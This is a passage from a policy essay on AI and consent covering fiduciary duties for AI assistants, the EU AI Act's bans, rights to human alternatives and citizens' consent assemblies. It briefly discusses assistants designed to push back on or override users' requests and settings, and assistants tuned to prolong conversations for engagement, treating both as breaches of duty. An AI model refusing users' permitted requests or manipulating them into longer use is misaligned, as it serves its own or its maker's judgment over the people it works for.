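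She also rejects his sliding scale. She says the line between high and low risk is unclear, and that a company that justifies a use by consent should obtain valid consent whatever the risk. She is right that the scale would tempt companies to label their own uses low-risk. But requiring full consent for every small use would increase requests and consent fatigue. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by permitting harmless uses without consent and reserving consent requests for uses that matter. Neither approach to notice helps people who read everything but still can't refuse.

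### Fiduciary duties for AI assistants

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea from personal data to AI assistants. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a developer can owe fiduciary duties to its assistant's users. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, which affect users' mental health and decisions. Users can't inspect any of this, and they come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more about themselves.

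These facts aren't quite enough, because an employer also has power over its staff without being their fiduciary. Lange adds that the developer must have undertaken to act for the user. It can do so by designing an assistant to present itself as attentive and concerned for her, and a denial in the small print doesn't necessarily cancel the undertaking. The duties therefore apply to companions, tutors and advisers, and to a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details. They are much less likely to apply to a tool used for a single session, and Lange leaves open whether they apply to models that people run on their own computers.

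| Duty | What the developer owes | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests above the user's | Training the assistant to prolong conversations for revenue |
| Care | To look for harms that users can't see | Never checking whether long use feeds some users' delusions |
| Candour | To disclose important facts and changes | Altering a companion's personality without notice |
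| Good faith | To use its control only for purposes users have authorised | Overriding users' settings to fit its own idea of how they should live |

A developer can breach its duty of loyalty without harming anyone, as in Keech. Lange says a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant, and by letting outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. Neutralising the conflict might well fail, because a company may have trained the assistant itself on measures of engagement, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice.

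Under the duty of care, a company has to watch users more closely to protect them from some harms, an awkward consequence that Lange acknowledges. For example, a user reading one conversation at a time may not notice that she has become steadily more isolated over six months, but the company could see it in her records.

Lange's argument is about people who chose to use an assistant, and it doesn't settle what developers owe people who had no choice, at work or elsewhere. An employee whose firm makes her use an assistant may rely on it just as heavily. If the duties come from reliance and from what the developer led her to expect, her lack of choice is no reason to reduce them. But someone who refuses to use the assistant in her word processor hasn't relied on it, so Lange's account doesn't cover her complaint about having to pay for it. Richards and Hartzog's duty fits her case better, since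 her documents are exposed to the company whether or not she uses the assistant.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on human-like design. A chatbot that behaves like a trusted adviser should have an adviser's responsibilities, which fall in practice on the company that makes it. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its main design proposals are:

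- An assistant would disclose conflicts of interest, perhaps at the top of a message. If payday lenders had funded the company, it would tell a user who asked about small-business loans.
- It would admit uncertainty and challenge users where appropriate, even if they then used it less.
- It would ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, and could delete conversations after a set time.
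- It would share what users tell it with outsiders only if they had clearly agreed, apart from rare cases such as a criminal investigation.

Asking people about privacy in every conversation would repeat the problem with cookie banners, since most would soon answer without thinking. It would be better to remember their choice and make it easy to change.

Disclosing conflicts of interest may also do less good than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain and colleagues had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. This supports Lange's order of priorities, in which a company must remove a conflict if it can, rather than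 just disclose it.

### Whether any legislature has enacted a duty of loyalty

No American legislature appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty for technology companies. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had a part headed "duty of loyalty", but that part consisted mainly of specific rules, such as a ban on collecting more data than necessary. The full House never voted on the bill.

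Vermont considered a similar bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to data loyalty* (2026), which was largely based on the federal one, according to DLA Piper's *U.S. Privacy Laws Legislative Update* (2026). The bill died in committee, as LegiScan's *VT H0812* (2026) records. In June the state enacted a different privacy law, which closely resembles Connecticut's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Connecticut's law gives people rights over their data but imposes no general duty of loyalty.

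States have moved faster on particular kinds of disloyal conduct. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws on chatbots and sorts their provisions by requirement, such as regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human or limits on encouraging people to stay online. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York went further in October by banning a dozen features of companion chatbots for under-18s. California has imposed a duty of care on social media platforms, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A platform can meet a duty of care without being loyal to its users, because it might avoid harming them and still steer them towards whatever pays it best.

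The EU has enacted something close to a loyalty duty, but only for a small group of companies. Under its Data Governance Act of 2022, companies that help people exercise their data rights and share their data must act in those people's best interest, and a recital calls this a fiduciary duty. The duty might cover a service that manages consent on a person's behalf, but not a company that adds an assistant to its own product.

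India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" for anyone who decides why and how to process personal data, much as EU law uses "controller". A data fiduciary must have consent or another legal ground for processing data, keep the data secure and report breaches. It may not process children's data in ways likely to harm their well-being, or aim advertising at children. But the act doesn't require it to put adults' interests before its own. The act also places duties on the people whose data it protects, who can be fined up to 10,000 rupees for violations such as making frivolous complaints.

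### What loyalty would require of a company with a cheaper plan

Suppose a software company adds an assistant to its $109 plan and raises the price to $159. It keeps the old plan but mentions it only to people who start to cancel, as the ACCC alleges Microsoft did. A duty of candour would require the company to tell every subscriber about both plans before renewal, which consumer law may already require.

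Loyalty would also affect the default. The company earns up to $50 more from each subscriber who does nothing, so it has a conflict of interest when it decides which plan they will get. Suppose that 70 out of 100 subscribers value the assistant at $10 a year and 30 value it at $80. If the company moves everyone to the dearer plan and nobody switches back, the subscribers' combined gain is

30 × ($80 − $50) − 70 × ($50 − $10) = −$1,900.

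A loyal company would leave them on the old plan and offer the assistant to those who want it.

Suppose a more expensive plan cost each of 100 subscribers an extra $50, and 60 of them valued what it added at $80 while 40 valued it at $10. The total gain would be $200, so the company could say the plan was good for its customers overall. That wouldn't satisfy a fiduciary duty, which is owed to each client individually. A lawyer can't justify overcharging one client by pointing to another who got a bargain. The company would still have to keep subscribers on their current plan or ask them before switching them.

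A duty of loyalty probably wouldn't require the company to keep selling the old plan forever. Lange accepts that developers may make profits and consider costs. Dropping a plan because hardly anyone wants it is different from dropping it because too many people have discovered it, so a regulator would need records of the company's reasons. Under Richards and Hartzog's version, a court might also decide that the duty covers data and online experiences but not prices.

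Under traditional fiduciary law, the company might have to hand over its profit from the switch, even if subscribers liked the assistant. But American federal courts would limit who could sue. In Thole v. U.S. Bank (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that retirees could not sue over claims that fiduciaries had mismanaged their pension fund, because their own payments had not changed. Subscribers who paid $50 too much could probably sue because they lost money. The Gmail users, who couldn't show what Gemini had read, would face much the same obstacle as before.

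### Who judges a user's best interests

A duty to serve a person's best interests is hard to apply when that person and the company disagree about what they are. Suppose a man argues about politics with an assistant until two every morning and has told it never to suggest a break. The assistant can respect his choice, which also keeps him online, or override it, which may help him but treats him like a child.

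Lange considers a developer that makes its assistant push back on requests more often because it thinks this is good for people. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance, so there is no commercial conflict or concealment. Lange still counts this as a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right about users' welfare, because users signed up for an assistant, not for the company's view of how they should use it. Lange treats changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse, or protect minors and third parties differently. Erickson would give the assistant somewhat more freedom. It could suggest a helpline to someone who seems to have a gambling problem, but it would still answer questions about vaping.

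The safest approach is to use the duty of loyalty mainly to rule out the company's own gain as a reason for its design choices, and to let users decide what is good for them. A court can't easily tell whether a user would be better off going to bed, but it can ask whether the company would have designed the assistant the same way if late-night use earned it nothing, and whether bedtime reminders are as easy to turn on as to turn off.

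That doesn't settle cases where illness may be distorting what someone wants. A person sliding into a delusion may ask the assistant to stop contradicting him. Lange notes that the developer has to judge when a user can no longer judge for himself, and suggests that independent reviewers check that decision. Reviewers can also be wrong, but unlike the developer, they don't profit from the user staying online.

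### People who are not users

Loyalty to a user may harm other people. A perfectly loyal hiring tool would serve the insurer, and a perfectly loyal assistant would help a man discuss his sister's lost job without asking what she wanted. Human fiduciaries have the same limitation. A divorce lawyer owes loyalty to one spouse, and other rules, such as the ban on helping a client commit fraud, protect the other spouse.

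Lawmakers could give some affected people a fiduciary claim of their own. Solove cites the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who argued in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020) that hiring platforms should count as fiduciaries. The bookkeeper can't check what the platform does with the work history she gives it, and fiduciary law exists to protect people who are dependent in this way. But the employer pays the platform to choose between applicants, and when 500 people apply for one job, the platform can't put each applicant's interests first. Duties that fall short of full loyalty would still be worth having: the platform could keep her information confidential, grade her competently, tell her what it had recorded and refrain from using her application for its own purposes.

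Fiduciary duties fit less well where people haven't entrusted anything to the organisation. Solove's duties bind an organisation that seeks consent, and a shop with a face recognition camera generally doesn't seek it. The shop also scans people partly to remove known thieves, so it can't be loyal to everyone who walks in. Its customers therefore need rules about what it may do to any of them.

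## Limits that consent cannot waive

A substantive limit is a rule that holds whether or not the people it protects have agreed to waive it. For example, a shop can't lock its fire exits or sell a heater that it knows will catch fire, even if every customer signs a form allowing it. Such limits suit AI systems that people can't practically avoid because they don't depend on anyone reading a notice, finding a setting or being able to refuse.

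### Workers who did not want wages

Minimum wage laws would achieve little if an employer could ask staff to waive them. The US Supreme Court considered a sincere waiver in Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor (1985). Followers of a religious organisation worked in its petrol stations, clothing shops and other businesses for food and shelter but no wages. Several testified that they were volunteers and didn't want to be paid. The court applied the minimum wage anyway. It reasoned that if such testimony were enough, employers could use their stronger bargaining position to get the same testimony from workers who did want wages. Unpaid labour would also push down pay at competing businesses, whose workers had not agreed to the waiver.

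Product safety law works similarly. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, consumer products must be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), this requirement applies to products containing AI and covers risks to mental as well as physical health.

Limits on AI can ban a practice, set minimum standards for it, or give people a way out of it. At a bank's call centre, for example, a ban might stop the bank from using software to judge its employees' moods. A minimum standard might require the bank to delete call recordings after a month. A way out might let callers reach a person instead of a chatbot.

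### Manipulation and social scoring

The best-known bans are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. They have applied since February 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with this year's changes.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely.

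The harm threshold excludes many practices. The European Commission says that a dark pattern can count as banned manipulation if it is likely to cause significant harm, but losing A$50 a year because a company hid its cheaper plan probably wouldn't qualify. The Commission's guidelines also allow a company to offer an AI companion whose human-like design makes people use it more, provided the companion isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A duty of loyalty would hold both companies to a stricter standard.

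Consent still matters here because it can determine whether a technique is manipulative. In an example from the guidelines, a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster is lawful if it is open about its methods and learners freely choose them.

Consent does not lift the ban on social scoring. An organisation may not score people over time on their social behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated context, or treat them worse than their behaviour justifies. For example, a housing office could not lawfully move applicants down its waiting list because software had detected them quarrelling online, even if they had ticked a box marked "I agree to be scored". Ordinary credit scoring is different because a lender deciding on a loan uses repayment records in a related context.

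### Emotion recognition at work and school

The Act also bans employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions. The main reason is the imbalance of power in these settings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The ban therefore protects employees even when they can't safely refuse.

The guidelines count job applicants as part of the workplace. If the bookkeeper applies for a job in the EU, the insurer can't use software to judge her enthusiasm from her face in a video interview, even if she has ticked a box to consent. A school can't require pupils to use a language app that reads their emotions, although an adult may choose to use the same app at home.

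The ban on emotion recognition has two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, and the European Commission reads both narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, but not to look for burnout or monitor general stress. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. An employer that measures anxiety among people who work with dangerous machines can't use the results to assess their performance.

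The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, but not from the words in an employee's emails. A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, closes this gap for people who work through delivery and ride-hailing apps. It bars the platforms' automated systems from processing any personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

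The Act gives customers less protection than employees. During a call, a bank may use software to detect anger in the customer's voice but not in the employee's. The Act classes this use on customers as high-risk, so it is lawful but subject to stricter standards. Yet a customer whose card the bank has blocked can't easily take her problem elsewhere.

### Live face recognition by police

Police may not use live face recognition in public places except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

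- finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police may start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

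These rules are much stricter than the Metropolitan Police's policy, which allows scanning in any crime hotspot that meets its criteria. But they don't give pedestrians a way to refuse when an exception applies.

The AI Act's ban doesn't cover shops, which have to follow data protection law, or police who run a photograph through a database afterwards. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the campaign group epicenter.works, describes how Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, so a practice outside the ban can still break the law.

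Article 5 also prohibits companies from building face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the web, as Clearview did. The European Commission adds that posting a picture of oneself on social media does not amount to consent to appear in such a database.

### The bans added in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more bans. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

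Nobody's consent can make child sexual abuse material lawful. For intimate images of adults, the consent that matters is that of the person depicted. Meta's Muse Image, by contrast, let anyone who typed an account name decide for the person depicted. An app designed to make intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove that person's consent. The ban covers only nudity and sexual activity, so it would not have stopped CNET's reporter from generating an image of a colleague as a pirate.

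A company that offers a general image generator breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without much technical work, and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An organisation also breaks the ban if it uses any AI system to make such images. But the Act doesn't regulate what individuals do in their private lives, so if a teenager at home makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, that is a matter for national criminal law.

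The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach people through their platforms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Regulators had already begun to act under older laws. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority had opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with Grok, X's chatbot.

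A ban spares people from having to refuse a system themselves only if someone checks that it is followed, and enforcement of the other bans has started slowly. National authorities do most of the enforcement. EU countries had to appoint them by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026, 19 months after the bans began to apply, that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

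### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It is less clear how far the act applies to a general chatbot that someone confides in.

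The same act lets a therapist use AI to record or transcribe a session if the client consents in writing. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. A client can therefore agree to an AI note-taker but not to an AI therapist, even if she understands both equally well.

### Minimum standards for using data

The GDPR's data minimisation rule allows a company to use only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. This applies whichever legal ground the company relies on, including consent. In Schrems v Meta (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this prevents a social network from using all the data it holds about someone for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type. Similarly, if an AI scribe vendor needs a recording only until the doctor approves the note, it can't keep the recording indefinitely just because the patient consented.

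The GDPR also requires companies to state a specific purpose when they collect data and bars them from using the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. This limit is easier to avoid, because a company can ask for consent to a new purpose. Minimisation has a weakness too, because regulators judge whether data is necessary for a purpose that the company usually chose itself. A company that promises an assistant that remembers everything about its user can claim to need far more data than one that offers a spelling corrector.

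Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, deals with part of this problem by letting a company collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide the product or service a customer asked for. It also bans the company from selling sensitive data, such as information about her health, even if she consents.

Standards can also let organisations use data without asking, if they accept strict conditions. Article 4a of the AI Act, included in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, allows companies to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in an AI system. An employer checking whether its hiring tool marks down disabled applicants must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, give the data to nobody else, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Asking for consent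 could make the test less reliable, because the applicants who refused might be the ones with most reason to fear discrimination.

The AI Act's main standards apply to high-risk systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefits offices use. The EU has postponed these standards to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the Act stops an employer from using AI to infer the bookkeeper's emotions but does little to ensure that the software grading her CV works.

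### Rights to a human or offline alternative

An exit, unlike a ban or a standard, gives people an equivalent option without AI, which can make their consent meaningful again.

The Biden White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate", and to reach a person quickly if the system fails. In 2024 the government told federal agencies to offer an opt-out from some AI decisions where practicable. The Trump administration's replacement policy of April 2025 kept the requirement for appeals but dropped the one for opt-outs.

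Several narrower rights are now law:

| Where | What people can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU, buying financial services online, since June 2026 | A human instead of a chatbot or similar tool before signing a contract | After signing, only in justified cases |
| EU, consumer credit, since November 2026 | An explanation of an automated credit assessment, a chance to respond and a review | The lender may still use software first |
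| Geneva, since 2023 | A constitutional right to "an offline life" | Later laws and courts have to work out the details |
| New York City, since 2020 | To pay cash in shops and restaurants | Covers payment, not AI |

Under the credit rule, a person may correct the result of a software assessment after a review, but borrowers can't opt out of the assessment itself. Geneva's right is the broadest, and 94% of the voters there approved it, but putting a right in the constitution doesn't ensure that offices have staff to serve people in person.

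Someone has to pay for the staff. Suppose a bank with 10,000 customers keeps a telephone desk that costs $90,000 a year, and 1,500 customers use it. If the bank charges only those who use the desk, each pays $60. If half of them then gave up and used the chatbot, and the desk cost the same to run, the remaining 750 would each pay $120. The desk could soon disappear without anyone deciding to close it. If the bank instead spread the cost over all its customers, each would pay $9.

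New York's cash law takes this second approach by barring shops from charging customers more for paying in cash. This is slightly unfair to customers who never use cash, as a wheelchair ramp is to people who can climb stairs. The case for making the bank pay is stronger when the bank has saved money by automating. If the chatbot saves it $400,000 a year, the bank can keep the desk, which costs $90,000, and still be $310,000 better off.

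An alternative also needs a minimum quality. Otherwise, a bank required to offer human service could comply with one employee and a two-hour queue. Some systems, such as face recognition cameras, cannot offer a way to opt out, so they need bans or standards.

### People who would gladly agree

Limits that consent cannot waive override the choices of people who know what they want. An Illinois resident who can't afford a therapist may have tried a chatbot, understood its faults and found that it helps. Illinois bars anyone from selling it to her as therapy, and doesn't pay for a human therapist instead. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not for her own good, and by that standard the ban seems to treat her as a child.

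The objection has less force against limits that still allow some uses for people who want them. EU employers may use emotion recognition to help a salesman practise his pitch, provided the results don't reach the personnel department or affect his job. He cannot agree to let his employer judge him by them. But no drafting will satisfy everyone, and lawmakers who ban a practice should admit that some people will be worse off.

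The Alamo case suggests one reply to Mill, which is that one person's agreement can harm others. Suppose 100 applicants compete for ten identical jobs, each worth $5,000 to whoever gets it. The employer offers to analyse applicants' emotions on video and favours those who accept. Every applicant dislikes the analysis enough that she would pay $100 to avoid it. The table shows what one applicant can expect:

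| | The other 99 refuse | The other 99 accept |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 10% chance, worth $500 | 5% chance, worth $250 |
| She accepts | 15% chance, worth $750 − $100 = $650 | 10% chance, worth $500 − $100 = $400 |

Each applicant does better by accepting, whatever the others do. They all accept, and each ends up with $400 instead of the $500 she would have had if all had refused. Ten people get the jobs either way, and the applicants have together lost $10,000. Each agreed freely in the sense that nobody threatened her, and better information would not have helped. A ban gives them the outcome they all prefer, which none of them could get by refusing alone.

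The example assumes that the analysis doesn't help the employer find better workers. This is fair here, because the AI Act cites serious doubts about the science behind emotion recognition, but it wouldn't be for every hiring tool. The example also assumes that the applicants are alike. An applicant who comes across unusually well on video might keep her 15% chance even when everyone accepts, and the ban would then cost her $150. So the argument justifies the ban to most applicants, but it doesn't show that the ban benefits her.

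Harm to others does not justify every limit on consent. One person's use of an AI therapist has little effect on other people, unless so many accept chatbots that insurers stop paying for human therapists. Illinois could defend its ban on AI therapy by citing that risk, or the difficulty of judging a therapist while ill, but its case seems weaker than the case for banning emotion recognition at work. A minimum standard for AI therapy, requiring testing and a way to reach a human in a crisis, would override fewer people's choices.

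### Who may set the limits

Legislatures usually set such limits, and their authority comes from elections. Workers can also set some, because the AI Act allows collective agreements that protect them better than the Act does. A union can refuse on behalf of all its members, which solves the applicants' problem in the example. But people who walk past a camera or share a search engine have no union to refuse on their behalf.

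Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies partly to fill this gap. They argue that data about one person often reveals something about others, as DNA does about relatives, so the decision shouldn't belong to individuals alone. A regulator or company would submit a request to use data for a particular purpose. Organisers would invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then select 30 to 200 members from the volunteers to match the population's make-up and perhaps its attitudes to privacy. The members would question both companies and independent experts. A recommendation would need at least 75% support to go forward, and a new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

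Kyi and colleagues explored such an assembly through speculative design, in which researchers imagine a future arrangement in detail to see what it would require. An outside expert checked whether their two scenarios were realistic. In one, an assembly lets websites use visitors' data to improve site design but not to run experiments involving advertising. In the other, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on people's old uploads. The researchers have not held an assembly and wrote both outcomes themselves, so the scenarios don't show what real members would decide.

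There is better evidence that ordinary people can reach agreement in this way. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which three quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90% support. But people who agree to spend days on a subject may differ from those who decline, even if their ages and incomes match.

Small assemblies can also misjudge the public by chance. If 70% of the population would support a use after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 has about a 16% chance of reaching the 75% threshold, and an assembly of 30 has about a 28% chance. If neither support nor opposition reaches 75%, the use should not go ahead, since nobody has given permission.

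The deeper weakness is that a majority can agree to something that some people have not agreed to. Kyi and colleagues accept that individuals would lose some control and suggest letting them opt out of an assembly's decision. That works for website tracking, where the assembly would in effect choose a default, but people can't opt out of street cameras, and Kyi and colleagues proposed collective decisions partly for such cases.

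The people who disagree may also suffer most of the harm. For example, most of the people the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged were Black. An assembly that matched London's population could have a white majority and approve the cameras with 80% support, though most of its members would run little risk of a mistaken stop. Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for groups with particular reasons for concern, but they don't settle what should happen if one of these disagrees with the general assembly. A law against discrimination settles part of that question, because it protects the minority however the majority votes.
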